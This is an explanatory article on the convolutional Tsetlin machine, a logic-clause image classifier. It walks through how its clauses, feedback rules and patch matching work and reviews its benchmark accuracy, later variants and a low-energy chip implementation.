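# The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine and Interpretable Image Classification

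## What is a Tsetlin machine, and why was convolution added to it?

The convolutional Tsetlin machine (CTM) classifies images with learned logical rules. Each rule names some pixels that must be on and some that must be off. The method tries every rule on every small patch of a picture and counts the matches as votes for or against a class. Ole-Christoffer Granmo developed it with five other researchers connected with the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research at the University of Agder in Norway. Their first preprint came out in May 2019 and the final version in December. *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) presents the method as an interpretable alternative to the convolutional neural network (CNN), then the dominant model for image recognition, and claims accuracy competitive with simple four-layer CNNs.

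A CNN filter is a small grid of learned numbers. The network slides the grid across the image, multiplies each number by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the grid. CNNs usually stack many layers of these filters, each working on the previous layer's output, and Granmo and colleagues object that the resulting models are complex and hard to interpret. They wanted to keep the sliding filter but replace its numbers with logic.

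The logic came from an existing method, the Tsetlin machine (TM), and the CTM inherits nearly all of its workings.

### Clauses and votes

*The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) introduced the TM, which accepts only true-or-false inputs. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, Granmo turned every pixel brighter than 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) into a 1 and every other pixel into a 0. This step is called Booleanisation. Each feature then gives two literals, the feature itself and its negation, so the 784 pixels of a digit give 1,568 literals.

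A clause joins a selection of literals with AND, so it matches an input only when all of those literals are true. If a clause includes neither a pixel nor the pixel's negation, the value of that pixel doesn't affect whether the clause matches.

The 2019 paper explains the rest with a machine small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and therefore four literals: x1, x2, not x1, not x2. It has two clauses:

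- "x1 and not x2", with positive polarity, which means that it votes for the class
- "x1 and x2", with negative polarity, which means that it votes against

For the input (1,0), the first clause matches, because x1 is true and x2 is false, and the second does not. The vote sum v is the number of matching positive clauses minus the number of matching negative ones, here 1 − 0 = 1. The machine assigns an input to the class if v is at least zero, so it accepts this one. For the input (1,1), only the negative clause matches, so v is −1 and the machine rejects the input. When x1 is 0, neither clause matches, so v is 0 and the machine assigns the input to the class.

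In Granmo's first formulation, a class was a list of clauses joined by OR, so one matching clause was enough. Granmo replaced the OR with a sum of votes to make the machine more robust against noise, since other clauses can then outvote one that matches by mistake. By default, half of the clauses are positive and half are negative.

With more than two classes, each class has its own clauses and its own vote sum, and the machine picks the class with the highest sum. A later variant, the coalesced Tsetlin machine, shares one pool of clauses among all classes and gives each clause a separate weight for each class, so the same clause can count for one class and against another. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Shende, Granmo and colleagues, 2025) applies this variant to photographs of faces as well as to digits.

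A team of Tsetlin automata, one for each literal, determines the contents of a clause. M. L. Tsetlin published the automaton in the Soviet Union in 1961. It is a simple learning device, a counter with 2N states. In states 1 to N the automaton excludes its literal from the clause, and in states N + 1 to 2N it includes it. In the small example, N is 3 and the automaton for x1 in the first clause is at state 4, so x1 is included. The automaton for x2 is at state 3, so x2 is excluded. The distance from the boundary works as a kind of memory, because a literal at state 6 stays in the clause after two steps down, while a literal at state 4 drops out after one. Granmo's MNIST machine had 4,000 clauses for each of the ten digits and 1,568 literals per clause, which makes nearly 63 million automata.

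### Training

The machine trains on labelled examples one at a time. For each example it computes the vote sum and then draws lots, clause by clause, to choose which clauses receive feedback. The odds depend on the vote target T, a number that the user sets:

- for an image of the class, the probability is (T − v)/2T
- for an image of another class, it is (T + v)/2T

In both formulas v stays within −T and T: any larger sum counts as T and any smaller one as −T.

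When T = 2 and the vote sum v is 1, the feedback probability depends on the image's class. If the image belongs to the class, the positive vote sum is correct, and each clause receives feedback with probability (2 − 1)/4 = 1/4. If the image belongs to another class, the vote sum is wrong, and the probability is (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. The two probabilities add up to 1 at any vote sum, as *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025) notes. Once v reaches 2, the probability for an image of the class is 0, so the image doesn't change any clauses.

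Granmo borrowed this cut-off from work on allocating scarce resources. A class usually contains several sub-patterns (people write the digit 7 with and without a crossbar), and the number of clauses is limited. When enough clauses recognise one sub-pattern to bring the sum up to T, further examples of it stop generating feedback, and the remaining clauses are free to learn other sub-patterns. A larger T puts more clauses on each sub-pattern, which makes the machine more robust. However, the machine needs more clauses overall, so it takes more computation to run.

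In a machine with many classes, each training image produces feedback for the clauses of two classes. It serves as a positive example for the correct class and as a negative example for one other class, which the machine picks at random.

Feedback takes three forms, which the table describes for positive clauses. Granmo (2022) adopted the names in brackets in *An Introduction to Tsetlin Machines* because they are easier to remember.

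| Feedback | Image | Condition | Effect on the literal's counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type Ia (Recognize) | Of the class | Clause matches and literal is true | Up one |
| Type Ib (Erase) | Of the class | Clause does not match, or literal is false | Down one, with probability 1/s |
| Type II (Reject) | Of another class | Clause matches, and literal is false and excluded | Up one |

For negative clauses Type I and Type II swap places, so that they learn the patterns of the other classes.

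Type Ia feedback makes a matching clause more detailed by pushing every literal that is true of the image towards inclusion. When a clause fails to match an image of its own class, Type Ib feedback gradually pushes all the clause's literals towards exclusion, making the clause less specific until it matches something again. When a clause matches an image it should not, Type II feedback pushes excluded literals that are false of that image towards inclusion. As soon as one of them is included, the clause stops matching the image, because one false literal makes an AND false.

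Suppose a positive clause contains only x1, the class consists of inputs (1,0), and the other class consists of inputs (1,1). The clause wrongly matches (1,1), so Type II feedback raises the two false literals, "not x1" and "not x2". Adding "not x2" gives exactly the rule that separates the classes, whereas adding "not x1" gives a contradiction. Type II feedback treats the two literals alike, but on inputs from the class, Type I feedback raises "not x2", which is true, and tends to lower "not x1", which is false. If the clause becomes a contradiction anyway, it never matches, and Type Ib feedback gradually removes its literals.

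The remaining setting is the specificity s, which controls how detailed the clauses become. Granmo's 2018 analysis makes its role quite exact. In that paper's basic version, the Type Ia step happens with probability (s − 1)/s. Let p be the share of the class's images on which the clause matches and the literal is true. The average movement of the counter under Type I feedback is then

p × (s − 1)/s − (1 − p) × 1/s = p − 1/s.

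So a literal tends to stay in the clause if the clause, with that literal included, still matches more than 1/s of the class's images, or a tenth of them when s = 10. A higher s lowers the threshold, so clauses can include more literals and describe rarer patterns. The 2019 paper always takes the Type Ia step, an option the 2018 paper calls boosting, which shifts the threshold slightly to 1/(s + 1). This calculation is only a guide to what s does, because it leaves out Type II feedback and the greater amount of feedback generated by poorly recognised images.

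Granmo used the same arithmetic to support a much larger claim, that the clauses of the best possible formula are Nash equilibria and other clauses are not. In a Nash equilibrium, no automaton in the team can expect to do better by switching, so learning would have no local optima to get stuck in. The proof for single clauses assumes that fewer than half of the labels are wrong and that every sub-pattern is common enough for the chosen s. Granmo describes the further step, from single clauses to a whole machine that arrives at the best formula, as a sketch, and it leaves open how many clauses and how much data the machine would need. It seems safer to treat the training rules as a procedure that works well in practice. *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* (Shende, Helin and colleagues, 2026), which Granmo co-wrote, describes the feedback probability as a heuristic. A neural network trains by reducing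 an explicit loss function, a formula that measures its error, and the paper adds one to the TM, which ordinarily has none.

The 2019 paper also gives each clause an integer weight, which is the number of votes the clause casts when it matches an image. Every weight starts at 1 and changes during training. If the clause matched the image, Type I feedback adds 1 to its weight and Type II feedback subtracts 1, but the weight never falls below 1. A clause that keeps matching the right images can therefore replace several identical clauses, which saves computation and allows finer adjustment of the votes. The weights affect how the automata move only through the vote sum.

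### From whole images to filters

The ordinary TM applies each clause once, to the whole image. Every literal therefore refers to one fixed pixel, and a clause that has learned a stroke in one place will generally miss the same stroke two pixels to the right. If the stroke can appear in twenty places, the machine may need twenty clauses for it, and enough training examples of the stroke in each place. Granmo (2023), in *An Introduction to Tsetlin Machines*, illustrates this with a picture of a flower in a field. A machine that takes in the whole picture has to learn what flowers look like at every possible location, whereas one that moves a small rectangle across the picture only has to learn when the rectangle encloses a flower.

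The stated reason for the CTM was accuracy. Granmo and colleagues put the ordinary machine's average on MNIST at about 98.5% and say that it struggles to compete with CNNs, of which even simple ones exceed 99%. (The latest version of Granmo's 2018 paper reports an average of 98.2%, also below the CNNs.) Fixed positions were one possible cause. In the 2018 paper, Granmo named another handicap, the reduction of each grey tone to a single bit. But the final version of the CTM also uses one bit per pixel, so any advantage it has over the ordinary machine must come from something else.

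In 2018, Granmo sketched a convolutional design that resembled a CNN more closely than the later Convolutional Tsetlin Machine did. A complete Tsetlin machine, with all its clauses and its vote, acts as the filter. It scans the image one small patch at a time and produces a map of its outputs for each class. A pooling step shrinks the maps, as in a CNN, and a new Tsetlin machine scans the result. Further layers repeat the process, and the clauses are meant to become more abstract from layer to layer. Each layer would train directly on the final label. Granmo conceded that it was unclear how best to train such architectures, and the 2018 paper reports no experiment with this one.

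The 2019 paper used a simpler design, with a single layer in which each filter is one clause and no maps are pooled or passed on. Each clause's pattern is compared with the patches of the image, and the clause then votes as before. The main advantage over the 2018 sketch is in training. Every clause still votes directly on the class, so the vote sum can guide its feedback exactly as in the ordinary machine, and there are no intermediate layers to train. However, a clause cannot build on patterns that other clauses have found. Granmo and colleagues left a two-layer version to future work, and researchers at Leeds Beckett University, Newcastle University and elsewhere have since proposed a layered design in *Multilayer Tsetlin Machine Architecture and Performance Evaluation*.

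## How does a convolutional clause match and learn from an image?

### From pixels to votes

The first step is to Booleanise the image. In 2018, Granmo used one fixed brightness threshold for this. Granmo and colleagues later used adaptive Gaussian thresholding, which compares each pixel with a weighted average of the 11 × 11 square around it, so a stroke can stand out in both dark and bright parts of a picture. A pixel can also have Z bits instead of one, which together encode a grey tone or a colour. For photographs of faces, Shende and colleagues divided each of the three colour channels into eight levels.

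A square window of W × W pixels then slides across the image, from left to right and from top to bottom, d pixels at a time. The pixels inside it at one position form a patch. An image of X × Y pixels yields

B = (⌈(X − W)/d⌉ + 1) × (⌈(Y − W)/d⌉ + 1)

patches, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The first factor, B_X, is the number of horizontal positions and the second, B_Y, the number of vertical ones. If d does not divide X − W evenly, the rounding adds a last window that hangs over the edge of the image. A step of 1 avoids this.

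The pixels of a patch don't show where it lies in the image, so the machine adds the patch's coordinates as true-or-false features, one for each horizontal position and one for each vertical position. Each patch therefore has W × W × Z + B_X + B_Y features and twice as many literals.

For MNIST, with 28 × 28 pixels, a 10 × 10 window and a step of 1, there are 19 × 19 = 361 patches. Each patch has 100 + 19 + 19 = 138 features, so a clause can include any of 276 literals, compared with 1,568 for a clause that covers the whole image. The convolutional clause is more compact, but the machine evaluates it on all 361 patches of each image.

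The clause matches a patch if all its included literals are true there, and it matches the image if it matches at least one patch. Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2021), in *Drop Clause*, condense this into a formula that amounts to

clause output = OR over all patches b ( AND over all included literals k ( value of literal k in patch b ) ).

The OR reduces 361 results to a single one, and the clause then votes exactly as in the ordinary machine.

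Computation grows linearly with the number of clauses and the number of patches. An image twice as wide and twice as high as an MNIST digit has 2,209 patches of this size, about six times as many. But the machine can evaluate different clauses and patches in parallel. When Granmo and colleagues raised the number of clauses per class from 250 to 8,000, a 32-fold increase, one pass through MNIST on their multi-processor server took only 2.5 times as long (39.0 seconds instead of 15.6).

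### The circle and the cross

Granmo's textbook works through the matching on a picture of 4 × 4 pixels, in which 1 stands for black:

```
0 0 0 0
0 1 0 0
1 0 1 0
0 1 0 0
```

The four black pixels form a small circle in the lower left. The 3 × 3 window fits into the picture at four positions. The rule outputs Circle if the window's top-middle, middle-left, middle-right and bottom-middle pixels are black and its centre pixel is not.

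| Window position | Rows of the patch | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 000, 010, 101 | False | Top-middle pixel is white |
| Upper right | 000, 100, 010 | False | Top-middle pixel is white |
| Lower left | 010, 101, 010 | True | All five literals are true |
| Lower right | 100, 010, 100 | False | Top-middle pixel is white |

False or False or True or False gives True, so the rule casts its vote for Circle.

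A cross differs from the circle only in its centre pixel, which is black. The ordinary machine would need a separate rule for each shape at each of the four positions, eight in all. The convolutional machine needs only one rule per shape, because its literals refer to places inside the window, which are the same at every position. In a larger 28 × 28 image, a 3 × 3 window has 676 positions, so the ordinary machine would need 1,352 rules, while the convolutional machine could still work with two.

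### Where the patch lies

Sometimes a pattern should count only in one part of the image. The textbook's example is the horizontal stroke at the top of a handwritten 7. A clause for this stroke can also match the foot of a 2, which looks much the same through a small window. Restricting the clause to the upper part of the image prevents this mistake.

Thermometer encoding makes such a restriction easy to state. It encodes a number from 0 to 3 with three features: X1 is true if the number is at least 1, X2 if it is at least 2, and X3 if it is at least 3. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 000, 100, 110 and 111. The literal "X1" then means at least 1, and "not X3" means less than 3. Together they allow only 1 and 2. One such pair bounds a range of columns and a second pair, on the vertical coordinate Y, bounds a range of rows, so four literals can mark out any rectangle of window positions. Ordinary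 binary numbers would need only two bits for the same four values, but a clause could not state ranges as easily.

A clause can include redundant position literals. In an example from Shende and colleagues, a clause includes the first and fourth of six thermometer features. Any position that is at least 4 is also at least 1, so only the fourth feature matters, and the clause matches positions 4, 5 and 6.

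The 2019 paper uses the opposite convention, in which a bit is 1 when the coordinate does not exceed its threshold. Both conventions can express the same ranges because every feature also comes with its negation. Nineteen positions need only 18 thermometer features, but the paper uses 19 in each direction, so an MNIST clause has 276 literals instead of the textbook's 272. The extra bit in each direction has the same value for every patch.

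In one of the same paper's artificial tests, a clause needs position to be reliable. Each image is a 4 × 4 grid of random bits, except for the 2 × 2 square in the upper right corner, which contains a diagonal for one class and a horizontal or vertical line for the other. Any particular diagonal also appears elsewhere by chance, about once in every two images. A reliable clause therefore needs four literals for the pixels and two for the corner, "X2" and "not Y1".

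A clause without position literals matches its pattern anywhere. Training decides, clause by clause, how much the location should matter.

### Learning from one patch

The CTM uses the same vote target and feedback types as the ordinary machine. Feedback depends on which literals are true, and the same literal can be true in one patch and false in another. For each clause that receives feedback, the CTM therefore picks uniformly at random one of the patches that the clause matched and applies the ordinary feedback to that patch's literals.

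If the clause matched nowhere, there is no patch to draw, and only Type Ib feedback applies, which in this case doesn't depend on the values of the literals. *torchtsetlin* (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026), a software library for graphics processors, still draws one matching patch uniformly at random for each image and clause.

Granmo and colleagues explain that the random draw is meant to let each clause extract one sub-pattern and to spread the clauses over different sub-patterns. The effect should be greatest for clauses that have no literals yet. During training, an empty clause counts as true everywhere, so it matches all 361 patches of a digit, and two empty clauses have only a 1 in 361 chance of drawing the same patch. One may begin to copy the bar of a 7 while the other starts on its stem. As a clause gains literals, it matches fewer patches, and later draws come from patches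 that already resemble its pattern. If the machine always took the first matching patch instead, every empty clause would start from the upper left corner, which is blank in most digits.

Drawing one matching patch at random for feedback makes false matches harder to remove, because including one false literal may not be enough. Suppose a convolutional clause for the digit 7 wrongly matches three patches of a 2. Type II feedback acts on only one of them. Even after the clause includes a literal that is false in that patch, it may still match the other two, and it casts its full vote if any patch matches, because its output is an OR over all patches. The machine may have to correct the clause several times before it stops matching the 2.

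A clause learns position literals from the same feedback as pixel literals. Suppose the top edge of the window is at row 3 when the clause matches the bar of a 7, and at row 15 when it matches the foot of a 2. Type II feedback on the 2 raises the literals that are false at row 15, including "not Y1" to "not Y15". Type Ia feedback on the 7 raises the literals that are true at row 3, including "not Y4" to "not Y18". The literals from "not Y4" to "not Y15" rise both times. If the clause includes any one of them, it stops matching the 2 but still matches the 7.

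Training won't necessarily find the most general rule, though. If circles are equally common at the four positions of the textbook's picture, a clause tied to a single position still matches a quarter of all circles. By the rough calculation for Type I feedback, literals tend to stay as long as the clause matches more than 1/(s + 1) of its class, so the position literals can survive if the specificity s is above 3. The machine might then learn a separate circle rule for each corner, although two rules would be enough for the whole task. Consistent with this, Shende and colleagues counted where each clause matched during training and found that clauses tended to specialise in a particular region of the image.

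### What a single layer cannot express

The OR discards the number of matches. A clause for a circle casts the same vote for a picture with one circle as for a picture with ten. Position literals offer a partial remedy, since one clause can look for a circle in the left half and another in the right half, but two circles in the same half still count as one. A CNN keeps a filter's sums for all positions as a map. If a later layer adds up or averages the map, two circles give a stronger signal than one. (A CNN that keeps only the largest number in the whole map loses the count just as the OR does.)

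Because a clause joins its conditions with AND, one included pixel with the wrong value stops a patch from matching, whereas it usually changes the sum computed by a CNN filter only a little. The CTM has to compensate by leaving doubtful pixels out of its clauses and by having many clauses vote together.

Relations between patterns are even harder to capture. A clause can specify that its patch lies in columns 8 to 11 of the image, but it has no literal for "three pixels to the left of a cross". Suppose every image in a class has a circle immediately to the left of a cross, anywhere in the image. If the window is too small to cover both shapes, one clause can match the circle and another the cross, and their votes add up. Without position literals, the votes are the same when the shapes swap places or are far apart. Clauses tied to particular regions can distinguish some of these cases, but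 each region needs its own clauses, which loses much of the saving from convolution. In a CNN, a second-layer filter combines neighbouring entries from several first-layer maps, so it can respond to a circle with a cross to its right wherever the pair appears.

The second CNN layer combines smaller patterns into larger ones, such as eyes and a mouth into a face, and it can use the same eye detector for many kinds of face. A CTM clause can't do this because it consists only of pixel and position literals, so a larger structure has to fit inside the window and be described in terms of individual pixels. The window can be enlarged, but this adds many literals. At one bit per pixel, a 10 × 10 window has 200 pixel literals and a 20 × 20 window has 800. If the window is as large as the image, there is only one patch, and the CTM becomes an ordinary Tsetlin machine.

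### Clauses that pass messages

*The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph-based version that adds the missing layers. Its input is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, where a node can be a word, a letter or an image patch. Each clause has one component per layer. The first layer's component tests a node's own properties. Where it is true, the node sends its neighbours a message marked with the clause's number and the type of edge it travelled along. The next layer's component tests which messages have arrived. The clause is true at a node if all its components are true there.

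The paper's main illustration is the task of finding three consecutive As in a sequence of five letters. Each letter is a node with edges to its left and right neighbours. In a suitable clause, the first component is "this letter is A" and the second is "messages have come from the left and from the right". In the sequence BAAAE, the three As pass messages to their neighbours. The first A receives a message only from its right, because the letter on its left is B, and the last A receives one only from its left. The middle A receives messages from both sides, so the clause is true there and matches the sequence. The clause needs no position literals and would match three consecutive As anywhere in the sequence.

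The edge types give clauses the relative positions that a CTM clause lacks. With a third layer, messages about messages arrive from two steps away, so the middle letter can take account of all five. A component can also test for messages from other clauses, which lets several clauses reuse one sub-pattern. Training still works through a single vote, and the machine applies the usual feedback to the whole clause, with the node properties and messages as its literals. The machine still joins the results from all nodes with OR, so it doesn't keep the number of matches.

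Most of the paper's image experiments don't use this new ability. For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Granmo and colleagues turned each patch and its position into a node but drew no edges between the nodes, so no messages could pass. They wanted to check that the graph machine then behaves like the convolutional one. They connected neighbouring nodes only in a further test on MNIST, with digits divided into irregular groups of pixels.

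## How accurate is it on image benchmarks?

Granmo and colleagues tested the CTM on one artificial task and three standard collections of small images. The artificial task is 2-D Noisy XOR, described above, in which a diagonal or a straight line appears in one corner of a random 4 × 4 grid. It has only 2,500 training images, and they flipped 40% of the training labels to test the machine's resistance to noise. With 40 clauses per class and a 2 × 2 window, the CTM still classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, compared with 91.05% for a simple CNN. This is good evidence that the CTM resists wrong labels, but rather weak evidence that convolution helps, because the plain TM reached 99.12%. The line is always in the same corner, so a machine that takes in the whole image can learn it too.

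### The 2019 results on digits, characters and clothes

The other three collections are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, which consists of cursive Japanese characters. Kuzushiji-MNIST is harder than MNIST because some characters have several quite different written forms. Each collection has ten classes, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 28 × 28 pixels. The CTM used one bit per pixel, a 10 × 10 window and 8,000 clauses per class, or 80,000 in all. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly. PreActResNet-18 is a much deeper CNN, with 18 layers.

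| Model | MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TM | 98.5 | 92.03 | 90.09 |
| Simple four-layer CNN | 99.06 | 95.12 | 90.00 |
| CTM, mean | 99.33 | 96.08 | 91.18 |
| CTM, peak | 99.40 | 96.31 | 91.50 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 99.56 | 97.82 | 92.00 |

On average, the CTM misclassified 67 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, compared with 94 for the simple CNN and 44 for the deeper one. On Kuzushiji-MNIST, the CTM made about half as many errors as the plain TM, but nearly twice as many as PreActResNet-18. On Fashion-MNIST, it made only about 11% fewer errors than the plain TM.

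These results depend on a large number of clauses. With 250 clauses per class instead of 8,000, mean accuracy fell to 98.82% on MNIST, 92.75% on Kuzushiji-MNIST and 88.25% on Fashion-MNIST, below the simple CNN on all three. The CTM needed 1,000 clauses per class on MNIST, 2,000 on Kuzushiji-MNIST and 4,000 on Fashion-MNIST to overtake the simple CNN.

The figures are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Each mean covers the last 100 of 250 training epochs (passes through the data) in a single run. The paper's confidence intervals, at most 0.01 points either way, therefore measure how much one machine fluctuates late in its training, not how much the result would vary between runs with different random numbers. The peaks are slightly too favourable because each is the best of the 250 epochs as measured on the test images, but they exceed the means by only 0.07 to 0.32 points.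 Granmo and colleagues also copied some baselines from earlier papers instead of running every model under the same conditions. They chose the datasets to study interpretability and describe them as rather simple for deep CNNs.

Between the first version of the paper and the final one, peak accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.40% on MNIST and rose from 96.21% to 96.31% on Kuzushiji-MNIST. Each change amounts to about ten test images, so it means little. Peak accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose more, from 89.56% to 91.50%, which moved it from below to above the 90.00% that the final version lists for the simple CNN. The final version added weights to the clauses, which may explain part of the improvement.

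### The 2026 re-run

In November 2026, Thambawita and colleagues repeated the experiments under stricter rules while comparing their new library with older Tsetlin machine software. They used published settings from earlier libraries and papers without further tuning, and took the accuracy from the final epoch rather than the best one. They ran each GPU library five times with different random seeds.

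With 2,000 clauses per class and 30 epochs, two of these libraries averaged 99.11% on MNIST, and a third averaged 98.94%. On Fashion-MNIST, the first two averaged 89.97% and 90.06%. They closely reproduced the 2019 paper's results for the same number of clauses, which were 99.22% on MNIST and 89.89% on Fashion-MNIST. The third library was less stable on Fashion-MNIST, averaging 88.37% with a standard deviation of about two points. In a single run with 8,000 clauses, it reached 90.70%, half a point below the 2019 paper's mean.

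The re-run also gives a better idea of what convolution contributes, because the 2019 paper lists settings for the CTM but not for the plain machine it is compared with. Thambawita and colleagues ran both kinds on MNIST with 2,000 weighted clauses per class, the same vote target and practically the same black-and-white images. The convolutional machines scored between 98.94% and 99.12%, and the plain machines in the same libraries scored between 98.07% and 98.17%. Convolution seems to remove about half of the errors, although the specificity and the number of epochs also differed.

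Adding clauses beyond this point barely improves accuracy on MNIST. Thambawita and colleagues tried between 1,000 and 64,000 clauses per class, this time setting aside 10,000 training images to decide when to stop. As long as the machine updated its clauses at least once every 64 images, accuracy stayed between 99.02% and 99.29% for every number of clauses. Each combination ran only once, so differences within that range may well be noise.

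Updating less often can greatly reduce accuracy. Graphics processors are fastest when they handle many images at once, but the vote sum can't stop the feedback partway through a batch, so the machine overshoots. On 2-D Noisy XOR, the new library matched the one-image-at-a-time accuracy of 99.6% with batches of up to 50 images. Accuracy fell to 92.5% with batches of 100 and to 60.5% with batches of 500, not far above guessing between two classes.

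The re-run is good evidence that the 2019 results didn't depend on one program or one lucky run. But it isn't an outside replication, because Granmo co-wrote this paper and wrote or co-wrote all the older libraries in its convolutional tests.

### Colour photographs

CIFAR-10 is a much harder test. Its 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, fall into ten classes, such as birds, cats, ships and trucks, which appear in many poses and against many backgrounds. Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo (2024) trace the progress of Tsetlin machines on it in *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites*. A 2020 master's thesis at the University of Agder compared several kinds of Tsetlin machine, and the CTM was the most accurate, at 60.7%.

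The next advance was Drop Clause, which Sharma and colleagues adapted from dropout in neural networks. At the start of each epoch, the machine switches off each clause with a fixed probability, and the dropped clauses neither vote nor learn until the epoch ends. This lowers the vote sum, so images of the class produce more feedback for the remaining clauses, which have to learn patterns that the missing ones had covered. They tend to learn these patterns in a different form, so when all the clauses return, the set is more varied and the machine overfits less.

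In a machine with 60,000 clauses, switching off half of them in each epoch, a method called Drop Clause, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.3% to 75.1% and cut training time per epoch by almost half. Switching off three quarters gave an accuracy of only 72.6%. The gains were smaller on the easier datasets. With a quarter of the clauses switched off, accuracy rose from 99.3% to 99.45% on MNIST and from 91.5% to 92.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Because the machine already reached 69.3% on CIFAR-10 without Drop Clause, the method accounts for less than half of the improvement since 2020.

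Sharma and colleagues also list Maxout, a neural network from 2013, at 86.8%. They suspect that Booleanisation causes much of the gap, since they reduced each colour channel from eight bits to one. The later experiments by Grønningsæter and colleagues partly support this. With a 5 × 5 window and 64,000 clauses, accuracy rose from 70.2% with one bit per colour channel to 75.4% with a thermometer encoding of each channel, which was still about eleven points below Maxout.

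### Teams of specialised machines

Granmo (2023), in *TMComposites*, instead combined four specialist machines, each of which receives the image in a different Boolean form. One used adaptive thresholding with a 10 × 10 window, and two used colour thermometers with windows of 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 pixels. The fourth used a histogram of gradients, a standard summary of the edge directions in each part of an image.

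The specialists train separately and meet only when they classify. Each one calculates its vote sum for every class. These sums can't simply be added up, because a machine with more clauses or a higher vote target produces larger numbers. The composite therefore divides them by the range of the machine's vote sums, that is, the difference between the largest and the smallest one across all images and classes:

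score of class i = sum over machines t ( vote sum of machine t for class i / range of machine t ).

Suppose machine A has a range of 1,000 and gives 310 votes to "cat" and 250 to "dog", while machine B has a range of 200 and gives 10 to "cat" and 60 to "dog". Adding the raw votes would classify the image as a cat, by 320 to 310. Dividing each machine's votes by its range first gives "cat" 0.31 + 0.05 = 0.36 and "dog" 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55, so the image is classified as a dog. The result changes because B's lead for "dog" is 25% of its range, while A's lead for "cat" is only 6% of its range.

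This only helps if answers with larger vote sums are more likely to be correct. To check, Granmo ranked the test images of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, by the highest vote sum the thresholding machine gave each image. Accuracy was lowest over all the images and rose towards 100% as he kept only those with the highest sums. From a handful of examples, he also concluded that this machine was most confident about large shapes and least confident about colour textures, and that the opposite was true of the thermometer machine.

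On CIFAR-10, the four specialists scored between 57.0% and 63.5% alone and 75.1% together. The combined score equals the Drop Clause result, though each specialist had only 2,000 clauses per class. The composite also reached 52.2% on CIFAR-100, where the best single machine scored 43.4%, and 93.0% on Fashion-MNIST, where the best single machine scored 91.1%.

Grønningsæter and colleagues extended the team to 22 specialists. They used seven ways of Booleanising the images and also trained some of the machines on mirrored copies of the photographs. The team reached 82.8%, a record for Tsetlin machines at the time. The variety of the specialists contributed more than their size. With 2,000 clauses per specialist, the team already scored 79.5%, and 32 times as many clauses added only 3.3 points. The largest version has at least 1.4 million clauses but is still four points behind the 2013 network.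 The same paper cites a Vision Transformer, a neural network with 632 million parameters, that exceeds 99%.

### Graph-based and fuzzy machines

The graph-based machine from the previous section can also take in several encodings at once, because each encoding can supply its own nodes. In the 2026 version of the graph paper, Granmo and colleagues compare it with a convolutional coalesced machine, using the same settings and 30 epochs for both:

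| Machine | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | 98.42 | 89.49 | 70.28 |
| Convolutional | 98.93 | 91.05 | 66.42 |

The paper's abstract highlights the graph-based machine's 3.86-point lead over the convolutional one on CIFAR-10. In that experiment, the graph-based machine received both thresholded images and colour thermometers, while the convolutional one received only the thresholded images. No messages passed between the patches, so the extra encoding is the most likely reason for the lead, as the paper acknowledges. The paper justifies the different inputs on the grounds that a convolutional machine would need the two encodings merged into one. Merging them seems quite feasible, since a CTM accepts any number of bits per pixel, and it would have made the comparison much more informative.

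Normally, one wrong pixel stops a whole clause from voting. In *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine*, Artem Hnilov (2025), an independent researcher, changed this rule so that a clause loses one vote for each literal that fails. If the maximum is 50 votes and 15 of a clause's 100 literals are false, the clause casts 35 votes. It casts none once 50 literals fail. A clause can therefore match many incomplete versions of its pattern, so the machine doesn't need a separate clause for each of them.

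On Fashion-MNIST this machine reached 94.68% with 8,000 clauses per class, compared with 93.0% for the composite. But its training data included flipped, rotated and enlarged copies of the images, and the composite's did not. Hnilov's smaller model is a fairer comparison because it was trained without such copies. It scored 93.19% with 20 clauses per class. An even smaller model scored 92.18% with two clauses per class, but each clause could contain up to 1,200 literals.

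These results don't directly test the CTM. Hnilov first ran fixed edge-detecting filters of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels over the images and turned their outputs into one long row of bits. Each clause was matched against the whole row, so it couldn't match a pattern in different places. If anything, the results suggest that strict matching limits accuracy at least as much as the lack of learned convolution does, at least on small images where the object is always centred.

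### A small model on a chip

For some uses, low energy consumption matters more than a few points of accuracy. *An All-digital 8.6-nJ/Frame 65-nm Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator* (Tunheim, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip built around a convolutional coalesced machine with only 128 clauses. All ten classes share these clauses, whereas dividing them up would leave each class with 12 or 13. A clause that detects a vertical stroke, for example, can count for the digits 1, 4 and 7 and against 0. The chip computes the vote sum for a class by adding that class's weights for the clauses that match, so it doesn't need to multiply.

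The model takes up 5,632 bytes. Each clause uses one bit for each of the 272 literals, to mark whether it includes that literal, and each weight uses eight bits. After being trained elsewhere, the model runs on the chip, which classifies 60,300 images per second and uses 8.6 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) for each. Tunheim and colleagues report that no other fully digital chip with similar accuracy on MNIST uses less energy per image, although an analogue CNN chip needs only 3.32 nanojoules. Because a clause's output is an OR over patches, the chip saves energy by no longer evaluating a clause for an image once it has matched one patch. In simulations, this halved the switching activity of the clause outputs.

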